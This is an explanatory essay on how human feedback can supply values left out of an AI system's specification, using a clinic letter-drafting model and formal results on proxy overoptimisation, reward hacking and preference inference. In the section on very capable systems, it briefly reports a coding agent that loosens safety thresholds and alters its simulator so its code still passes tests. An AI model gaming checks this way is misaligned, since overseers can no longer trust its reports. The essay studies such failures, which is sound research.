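# Human feedback as a source of values that a specification leaves out

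## What a specification leaves out

People who build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to tell it what counts as a good result. They may write a reward function, which is a formula that scores what the system does, or a prompt in ordinary English, or a long policy document. Whatever they write omits some of what they care about. Developers therefore often also show people what the system produces, collect their responses, and train the system on them. Whether and when those responses can supply what the instructions left out depends on the people giving them as well as on the system.

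Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft letters to patients. The practice manager gives the model one instruction, that letters must be accurate and under 150 words. She does not say whether they should be gentle or blunt. The model receives a laboratory report and writes, correctly and in 60 words, that the patient's biopsy shows cancer and that she should ring to book a scan. The letter follows the instruction, but a doctor who read it might well refuse to send it.

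The *specification* is everything that people explicitly tell the system about what counts as good, which here is the manager's instruction. *Evaluative dimensions* are respects in which outputs can be better or worse, such as accuracy, length and gentleness. A *missing value* is an evaluative dimension that matters to the people concerned but that the specification does not mention. Gentleness is a missing value here because the manager did not ask for it, even though the model may have been trained on thousands of kind letters. The *inputs* are everything the system has before anyone responds to its outputs, including the specification, the patient's file, anything else it observes, and the text its developers trained it on. *Feedback* is a person's response to an output, such as the doctor's refusal, a choice between two drafts, a rating, a correction, an edit or a comment.

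A longer instruction would leave out less, but it would still leave something out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, is vastly longer than the clinic's one sentence. It still acknowledges that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this gap mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective refers to only J of them, where J < L. In their example, the designers of a platform that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the objective. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, unlike revenue. In the clinic,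 J = 2, and a machine that pushes hard on those two attributes may worsen the others. The model's assumption that more of every attribute is better fits the clinic badly, though, because a letter can be so gentle that the patient fails to grasp that she must ring today.

### Four reasons for an omission

The manager may have forgotten. Perhaps she had just dealt with a complaint about a wrong dosage and another about a three-page letter, and wrote down what was on her mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tried to measure how much people forget. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then gave them a master list of 28 objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones. The 62 students who completed the task ticked 13.6 on average, of which they had thought of 6.0 unaided and recognised the other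 7.6 only on seeing them. In another study, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, and still missed more than half of their objectives (7.9 of 14.8). The students rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed (6.8 against 7.4 on a nine-point scale).

The checklist may have exaggerated how much people forgot, since an item like "personal growth potential" is easy to tick once someone suggests it. The researchers did include a bogus objective in the internship study, and students rated it at only 2.9, but it appeared only at the rating stage and not on the checklist, so it doesn't show how readily people tick items. Students were also generous in matching items on their own lists to the master list, which would understate how much they had forgotten. I would not rely on the exact fraction,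 but people clearly do leave out things they regard as important.

When someone has forgotten a value, feedback can work as a reminder, as when the doctor sees the cold letter and remembers that she minds. Other reminders are possible too. In later experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. A clinic could try these methods before the model drafts anything.

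Alternatively, the manager had gentleness in mind but judged it too much work to write down. To state it properly, she would have to say that a letter about cancer should be gentle, a reminder about a routine blood test can be brisk, a third reminder to a patient on a dangerous drug should be blunt, and so on for every kind of letter the clinic sends. Feedback saves labour here because the doctor rules only on the letters that actually turn up.

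A value can also be tacit, meaning that people recognise it but cannot state it. An experienced nurse may recognise a cold letter without being able to define coldness. She can still sort drafts into those she would send and those she would not. Her feedback then has to convey the value through examples, because she cannot describe it.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes learning by example. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy might wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he moves, or whether he puts the hat under the seat. He relies on common sense and what he knows of the things adults think important. The nurse's verdicts would leave the model in much the same position. Hart's story doesn't show that some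 values can't be put into words, since the father could have stated his rule.

The last possibility is that there was not yet anything to write down. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Hart used it in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that the language of a rule could never settle any case by itself. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart adds that people who make rules are ignorant of future facts, so they have a "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who made the park rule had thought of cars, buses and motorcycles, and had decided that quiet was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers have no view about toy cars, not even a forgotten one. They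 now have to choose between some of the quiet and the child's pleasure, which makes their aim more definite.

A clinic's specification might not anticipate a letter that imitates a particular doctor's manner so well that the patient will assume the doctor wrote it. Nobody at the clinic had to decide whether such a letter was comforting or deceptive when only the doctor could write that way. Asking for feedback gives people an occasion to decide, and they may form their criteria as they judge.

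The reason a value was left out affects what we can ask of feedback, even though the manager's instruction reads the same in every case. If people forgot to mention the value, found it too laborious to write down, or hold it tacitly, it existed before the model drafted anything, so their feedback can report it correctly or incorrectly. If they form the value when they see the output, there is no earlier fact for their feedback to match, and we can ask only whether they would stand by their decision later.

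### Contracts have gaps too

Lawyers and economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, because a contract also specifies what an agent should do. A complete contingent contract would set out the agent's duties and pay in every possible state of the world, but economists regard such contracts as usually impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. Although the order looks complete, neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

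Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, review economists' explanations for gaps in contracts and find close parallels in the design of reward functions. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting is expensive, and some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. These reasons are close to the clinic's four, but economists also discuss strategic silence, where one party avoids raising a contingency because doing so would reveal information to the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this applies less obviously to AI, since a designer does not bargain with the machine. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

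Human contracts work anyway because the written terms are only some of the terms. Suppose a firm pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. The contract does not mention vases. She walks around it because she expects that if she broke it she would lose money, her job or her good name, or feel ashamed. Lawyers use "implied terms" for the obligations that courts, customs and shared norms read into an agreement. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such terms, so it ignores the vase. A human secretary given the clinic's instruction would act as the worker does, and soften the letter about the biopsy without being asked.

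Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers can no more write down all the implied terms than they can write a complete contract. A robot told to move boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a machine therefore needs to be able to predict how a community would judge an action that the reward function does not cover. They were writing about agents with hand-designed rewards. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing starts with more information about such judgments, though how much more is a separate question.

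Feedback can partly fill the role that courts play for contracts, by settling particular cases after the fact. Hart shows that the law sometimes relies on this by design. Where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule, the law requires "reasonable care" and leaves the courts to decide what was reasonable. The law can forbid killing outright because so few considerations outweigh a life. Similarly, the clinic can require accuracy in advance because it would accept a false statement in hardly any letter. How gentle to be depends on the particular letter, just as what counts as reasonable care depends on road conditions.

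The comparison with a court is limited because a court applies standards that a community shares, while a doctor who rejects a draft may be expressing only her own taste. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield insist that a community's norms emerge from the interaction of many people and cannot be reduced to individual preferences.

### Values and preferences

A preference, as economists and most AI researchers use the word, is a ranking of options, such as one letter over another. A value is one thing that may lie behind a ranking. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. When someone puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure from others. A ranking also leaves out reasons, so it cannot distinguish a person who values honesty because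 it makes trust possible from one who values it for some other reason.

Research on *value alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, often does not distinguish preferences from values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) observes that the field tends to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Two of the researchers assessed each paper using a list of questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, 9% base values on principles, and 91% do not identify any specific group of people whose values the system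 should follow.

I would treat these figures with some caution. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22. On preferences versus principles, kappa was 0.47. The paper gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen questions in its table average about 70%. Three of the four starting papers also have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers descended from them were always likely to focus on preferences. I would therefore read the 82% as a description of influential work on learning from feedback, not as a finding about AI ethics in general. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a review of 172 articles, supports the complaint about vagueness, describing the use of the phrase "value alignment" as often imprecise.

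Preferences are still evidence of values. The doctor's choice of the softer draft is good evidence if she chose it for its gentleness and poor evidence if she was in a hurry and took the one on top. It also matters which choice she faced. Edelman and colleagues point out that to find out whether someone values integrity, one has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, and that picking the right ones already takes some idea of what integrity is. It matters whose preference it is too, because the doctor chooses the draft but the patient has to read the letter.

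Once the manager has left gentleness out of the specification, the letters can get it from the people at the clinic only if several things go right. The model has to produce drafts that visibly differ in gentleness. Someone has to notice the difference and respond to it, for example by choosing the gentler draft or rewriting the blunt one. The learning system has to attribute that response to gentleness rather than to another feature of the draft, such as its shorter sentences. Finally, the model has to keep the value through further optimisation.

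## What optimisation does to a value it does not mention

Leaving gentleness out of an instruction need not do harm. A letter of 60 words meets the clinic's instruction as well as one of 140, so a model that merely complies has room to be kind. The problem arises when the clinic turns the instruction into a score and trains the model to maximise it. Suppose the clinic rewards the model for each correct fact it fits within the 150 words. The sentence "I am sorry to have to tell you this" then takes up nine words that the model could use for rewarded facts.

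A *proxy objective* is an incomplete objective that a system optimises in place of what people want. *Overoptimisation* means pursuing a proxy so far that what people want gets worse while the proxy still improves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an objective that covers only J of the L attributes people care about. They use the model to work out when overoptimisation is unavoidable and how a person can counter it by revising the objective during optimisation.

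### The model and its two theorems

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a function that also increases with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

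The person gives the machine a proxy that depends on J of the attributes and rises with each of them. Starting from the current state, the machine moves the world gradually through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the machine behaves.

By Theorem 1, if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose gentleness were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free resources that the machine could use to improve accuracy. Accuracy counts towards the proxy, so the proxy would rise, which means the machine had not settled. The proof requires only that gentleness use resources that accuracy could use instead. If gentleness uses none, lowering it frees nothing and the proof fails.

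The floor may also be tolerable. If the coldest letter the model can write is merely brisk, the clinic can live with it. Theorem 2 therefore gives two conditions under which the outcome is certain to be bad:

- For any level of utility u, the possible states that give the person at least u form a compact set. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
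- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low floor.

If the first condition holds, then for any utility level u, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at u or below. This holds whichever J attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the machine takes.

The first condition fails if, for example, a person would always swap one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and resources always allow a swap at that rate. A machine could then keep making the swap forever without making her worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical restrictions on U and C, the condition holds if returns diminish, so that spending more on an attribute yields less and less extra utility, tending to zero.

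A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that it did not justify assuming that utility increases with every attribute. For the clinic, replacing "gentleness" with "closeness to the right degree of gentleness" partly fixes this, because more closeness is always better. But the argument then requires that getting closer to the right degree of gentleness use up words or some other resource, and sometimes it will not.

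This model also assumes that the machine has no concern for the person beyond the proxy, an assumption that is too pessimistic for a language model that has learned something about kindness from its training text. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for such concern. Its agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the true objective drives the rest. The paper proves that the agent puts either too little effort or the right amount into the dimensions that the evaluation omits, never too much.

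For example, suppose accuracy and gentleness matter equally, the clinic evaluates only accuracy, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. By our own calculation, gentleness then gets 20% of the effort when it should get 50%. This is neglect, but far milder than a drop to the minimum. The result depends on the assumption that λ is above zero, so it doesn't show how strongly an evaluation influences any real model.

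### A recommender in numbers

For the content platform, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define utility as the sum of revenue, quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the scarcity of users' attention and of screen space.

We chose the starting point and the floors for this example, and the numbers that follow are our own calculations. Let every floor be zero, because below zero the squares would grow again and lowering an attribute would no longer free resources. Let the platform begin at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order just given. The squares sum to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so no resources are left over, and utility is 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality. Suppose it raises those two together and lowers diversity and well-being together.

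| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective raises utility at first, because the platform had been neglecting revenue and quality. Utility peaks at 20, the highest value the constraint allows, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy gains about 0.14 and the designers' utility falls by about 1.86. A team that looked only at the proxy would see steady improvement.

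Whether the designers end up worse off depends on where they started. From (1, 1, 2, 2), with most of the resources unspent, the same proxy would raise utility from 6 to 14.1. Because no attribute can fall below zero, optimising this proxy cannot leave utility below 14.1. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 require attributes that can fall much further, as when a community can always become more hostile.

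### Revising the objective along the way

The designers could stop at 20 if they were allowed to change the objective. In the interactive version of the model, the person sees the state at regular intervals. Each time she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

To choose a good proxy, she needs to know how much extra utility each attribute would add per unit of resource spent on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the attribute's *sensitivity* and write it as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the recommender, an attribute with value x has sensitivity 1/(2x), so the attributes with the lowest values are the most sensitive.

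In Theorem 3, the person puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy, which is her own utility function with every other attribute held at its present value. Close enough to the current state, any change that raises the proxy then also raises her utility, provided that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it changes no attribute more than it must to achieve its gain on the proxy. It therefore takes resources from the omitted attributes only to spend them on the ones in the proxy, where they do more good.

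This reasoning holds only while the chosen attributes remain the most sensitive. In Proposition 4, the person checks again before that changes and chooses a new proxy, so each period of safe optimisation is followed by another.

At the start of the recommender example, revenue and quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue plus quality is the right proxy to begin with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and no pair of attributes is a better choice than another, so the designer switches the system off and keeps her utility of 20. If she checked late and found revenue and quality at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3.7, diversity and well-being would be the more sensitive pair, and she could tell the system to maximise those for a while.

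She reaches the best state partly because the example is so symmetrical. A proxy with J attributes can no longer guarantee an improvement once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), for instance, three sensitivities are tied, so a proxy with two attributes can't guarantee an improvement even though utility is only 19.2.

The person only has to recognise what most needs attention now and how to trade off the few attributes in the proxy, without writing down everything she cares about. A doctor who reads this week's letters may well manage that, even if she could never write a complete policy on tone. Still, the proof relies on some demanding assumptions.

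The person must see the state of the world, including the attributes missing from the proxy, and judge correctly how much a change in each one would matter to her. An attribute may be missing because it is hard to measure, like community well-being. People who judge outputs often cannot see everything that matters, so this assumption may fail where she most needs it to hold. In the model, she can also hand over a correct new objective directly, which gives much more information than a doctor gives a clinic by rejecting a letter.

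Proposition 3 shows that the guarantee holds only if the machine is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing. A wasteful machine could gain revenue at a rate of 0.01 while destroying diversity at a rate of 100, and the proxy would still go up. However soon the person steps in, a sufficiently wasteful machine will already have done more harm than good. The best result she can guarantee is a gain of zero, which she gets by switching it off immediately. The clinic's first letter was similarly wasteful, because it left out all sympathy while leaving 90 words unused.

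The machine must also move slowly compared with how often she checks. If the platform went from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 7, 1, 1) between two checks, utility would be 16 both times, and she would have missed the point in between where it was 20. In the model she can still return the system to an earlier state, but some real actions, such as a clinic sending a letter, cannot be undone.

Finally, the machine must let the person change its objective or switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement but do not explain how to meet it.

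Some experimental evidence suggests that a correction can stop working when optimisation goes further than it did while people were making the correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method that adds a learned correction to a faulty reward function. The repaired functions generally kept working when used to train new systems or to train for longer. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than it had during the repair. One environment is not much evidence, but the model gives reason to expect such failures.

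### Leaving the other attributes alone

A different remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything that the proxy omits. Proposition 2 shows that if the omitted attributes keep their current values, and the proxy is the person's utility function with those values filled in, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Overoptimisation therefore cannot occur, and nobody has to monitor the machine to prevent it.

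Forbidding the machine to change diversity and well-being can prevent any gain in utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), those two already use 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and quality have no room to grow and utility stays at 16. The restriction works better when there are resources to spare. Starting from (1, 1, 2, 2), the restricted machine raises utility to 17.6, compared with 14.1 for the unrestricted machine.

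Stopping a model from making letters less gentle is also hard, because someone has to be able to detect a loss in gentleness, a quality the clinic never mentioned. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult.

They also show in Proposition 5 that the two remedies work better together. At each check, the person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. In the recommender example, she might first let it trade diversity for revenue, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Letting it then trade well-being for quality leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. In theory, this procedure always converges on the best possible state, even from states like (4, 4, 4, 7.2) where revision alone can get stuck. In practice,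 it has all the requirements of both remedies.

### Mentioning every value is not enough

A proxy can include all four attributes and still be too simple, so the designers would not necessarily solve the whole problem by listing them. Neth (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth criticises the original model for considering only proxies that leave attributes out.

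Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that if any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is bad for the person, some proxy of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to that state. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely.

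In the recommender example, the result depends heavily on the weights (again by our own arithmetic). If the designers include all four attributes but give revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others, the system ends with a utility of about 10.3, worse than the 14.1 they got by leaving out diversity and well-being. If they instead give revenue and quality twice the weight of the other two, it ends at 19.0, close to the maximum. So a person's feedback has to convey that gentleness matters and roughly how much, though in this example a rough idea is enough to get a good result. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

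### What changes when the system is very capable

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similarly gloomy conclusion without dividing value into attributes. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not how the system achieves it. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The engineers could correct any one failure once they noticed it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

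They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the performance of a system that acts without any information. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower baseline is the performance of a highly capable system that maximises an arbitrary objective.

By their main theorem, a fixed objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number p is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the system might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, most of the safe outcomes the designer had in mind will be impossible, so the objective has to provide for about 1/p alternatives.

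How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the best possible outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5, the lower baseline is 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for its spread), and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. A large set of human judgements could easily exceed that. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

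The theorem also assumes that when the system learns how good one outcome is, it learns nothing about any other. If that were true of letters, feedback would be nearly useless, because a doctor's verdict on today's letter would not help with tomorrow's. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for an agent that runs an electricity grid, but less plausible for the clinic, where a competent model can write a gentle letter to almost any patient.

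Their other main result is that, under a mild condition, however little information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than uninformed behaviour if the designers restrict the system's capabilities enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm, as in the recommender example, where utility rose to 20 and then fell to 14.1.

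This applies to any objective that people fix in advance, including one learned from their choices. If a clinic collected thousands of its doctors' judgements, fitted a reward function to them and then optimised it without asking the doctors again, it would still be using a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues expect designers to do better if they keep updating the objective as they watch the system act, but leave to future work the question of when that would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

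## Why the inputs alone do not determine the missing value

A model that drafts letters for the clinic has the patient's file and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A sufficiently intelligent model might infer from these that the clinic wants gentle letters, without anyone commenting on its drafts. But even a very intelligent model can't infer this if neither the file nor the writing contains any evidence of what the clinic wants.

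### Two clinics with the same inputs

Suppose two clinics use the same model. Both managers ask for accurate letters under 150 words, and both clinics hold identical records, so the model receives the same inputs from each. But the clinics want different letters, for reasons nobody has written down. The first wants gentle letters because its doctors think frightened patients stop reading, while the second wants blunt ones because its doctors think a softened letter leaves patients unsure whether they have to act.

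Let x be the inputs and f the rule, however complicated, that the model uses to turn inputs into letters. Both clinics receive f(x), because their inputs are the same. If f(x) is gentle, the second clinic gets the wrong letter, and if f(x) is blunt, the first one does. A cleverer rule can change which clinic gets the wrong letter, but no rule can give both clinics the right one.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the model writes gently with probability q, it fails the first clinic with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q. These add up to 1, so at least one clinic gets the wrong tone half the time or more. The argument applies only where no single letter would satisfy both clinics. If both would accept a moderately gentle letter, that compromise would work.

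The model could instead ask, "Should these letters be gentle or blunt?" Both clinics would see the same question and give different answers, which would solve the problem. But each answer is a person's response to the model's output, so it is feedback.

A value is *identifiable* if the available data determine it. Here "this clinic wants gentle letters" and "this clinic wants blunt letters" fit the inputs equally well, so the value is not identifiable from them.

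### Why thinking for longer does not help

Suppose the model knows that 70% of clinics want gentle letters and 30% want blunt ones. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise these odds in the light of its inputs:

P(gentle | x) / P(blunt | x) = [P(x | gentle) / P(x | blunt)] × [P(gentle) / P(blunt)]

The first ratio on the right compares how likely each kind of clinic is to supply these inputs. If both are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3. However long the model reasons, it should still be 70% confident that this clinic wants gentleness.

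Its best policy is to write gently every time, which suits 70% of clinics and fails the rest. Writing gently only 70% of the time would be worse, getting the tone right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A doctor's verdict on a draft could change the estimated 70% chance that the clinic wants gentle writing, because doctors at the two kinds of clinic would tend to give different verdicts.

Reasoning helps a model that has not yet made full use of its inputs. It might have overlooked a complaint in the file from a patient who found an earlier letter brutal. If such complaints are more common at one kind of clinic, the likelihoods were not equal and 70% was the wrong answer. More reasoning can make the model's estimate only as accurate as the inputs allow.

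Information theory has a general version of this point, called the *data-processing inequality*. Let V be what the clinic wants, X the inputs, and Y anything the model computes from them, such as a draft, a long chain of reasoning or a critique of its own work. The *mutual information* I(V; X) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about V. As long as Y depends on V only through X,

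I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; X).

Processing the inputs cannot create information about what the clinic wants. At odds of 7 to 3, the uncertainty about V is 0.88 bits. If the inputs carry no information about V, I(V; X) is zero and nothing computed from them can reduce that uncertainty. Even if the model generated verdicts from a thousand imaginary doctors, they would add no information about this clinic. A real doctor's verdict can add information because it depends on what she wants as well as on the draft.

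### How much depends on the inputs

The argument holds only for a fixed set of inputs. If the managers add a complaints log or a link to the clinic's website, the model may be able to tell the two clinics apart. No two real clinics have identical records, and training text contains a great deal about how people like to receive bad news. The example therefore cannot show that a model needs feedback to learn anything about tone.

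A model can also guess the missing value correctly when the inputs don't determine it. If 99% of clinics wanted gentle letters, and the inputs were equally consistent with a clinic that wanted them and one that didn't, the model couldn't tell from the inputs which kind of clinic it was writing for. But if it always wrote gently, it would fail only one clinic in a hundred. How good such guesses are in practice is an empirical question.

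If people who want different things could have supplied the same inputs, no system can determine from those inputs alone which of those people it is serving. Even a more capable model would need new information.

The condition is least likely to matter for values that almost everyone shares, and it is easiest to meet for values that people have not yet formed. For example, two clinics with identical records could make opposite decisions the first time each sees a letter that imitates one of its doctors.

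### What past behaviour leaves open

The most promising addition to the inputs is a record of what people do. Suppose each clinic uploads ten years of letters its doctors wrote by hand. If one clinic's letters are gentle and the other's are blunt, the model can probably tell the clinics apart.

But suppose the letters in both archives are blunt. Doctors at the first clinic would have preferred to be gentle, but they wrote at the end of long shifts and kept their letters short. Doctors at the second wrote bluntly because they believed in being blunt. A model that assumed the letters showed what the doctors preferred would keep producing blunt letters that the first clinic's doctors never wanted to write.

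*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty with the archives is general. They call a person's behaviour across every situation she might face her *policy* π. They explain the policy by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how she turns what she wants into action, including any haste, bias or confusion. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so that lack of data is not the problem.

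Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever an assistant then does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

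They construct three absurd but compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. For a doctor who writes blunt letters, the pairs amount to these explanations:

- She wants nothing at all, and writes blunt letters regardless. (The reward is zero everywhere and the planner simply outputs her policy.)
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
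- She hates exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A less absurd example involves poker. Alice holds a full house, which will beat Bob's hand unless he has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but combined with different beliefs about Bob's cards, both lead Alice to call.

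### Whether simplicity can settle it

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This principle, Occam's razor, might seem to rule out the hypothesis that the doctor hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann test it by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.

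A program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. A preference for simplicity does not exclude them, because they are already close to the minimum complexity.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function R from its negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. For example, the behaviour of a doctor who pursues gentleness imperfectly also fits a doctor who wants the opposite and imperfectly avoids it. The two descriptions differ by a pair of minus signs, so the programs that express them are almost the same length.

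Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the degenerate ones, so an observer using the razor would favor the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, with weaker support than the results they prove. They point out that human biases are intricate. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that a very long search has not produced a simple method for separating wants from biases.

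The sensible explanation is complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a doctor's behaviour might represent what she wants and how she pursues it. In that case, the sensible explanation would be at least as simple as the degenerate ones, which need the policy plus a little more. But the version with both signs reversed would still be about as simple, so choosing the simplest explanation would not settle what she wants.

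A model can still predict what the doctors will write, because every compatible pair leads to the same predictions. The choice of pair matters once a model tries to achieve the doctors' aims better than they do, for example by writing the gentle letters they were too tired to write.

### Normative assumptions

To separate wants from mistakes, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that observation alone cannot supply. For example, an observer could discover that doctors write more bluntly when tired, but would need a normative assumption to conclude that the letters they write when rested are closer to what they want.

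Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give more examples of such assumptions. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values should override her tastes when the two conflict. They compare these assumptions to the labelled examples that a learning algorithm needs when most of its data are unlabelled. Programmers may supply some without noticing, when they correct what look like obvious errors, but Gorman and Armstrong think writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

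A reward R and a planner p together determine a policy π. Many pairs produce the same policy, so knowing the policy leaves some uncertainty about the pair. The inequality H(R, p) > H(π) expresses this gap, where H measures uncertainty in bits. Normative assumptions have to supply the missing information.

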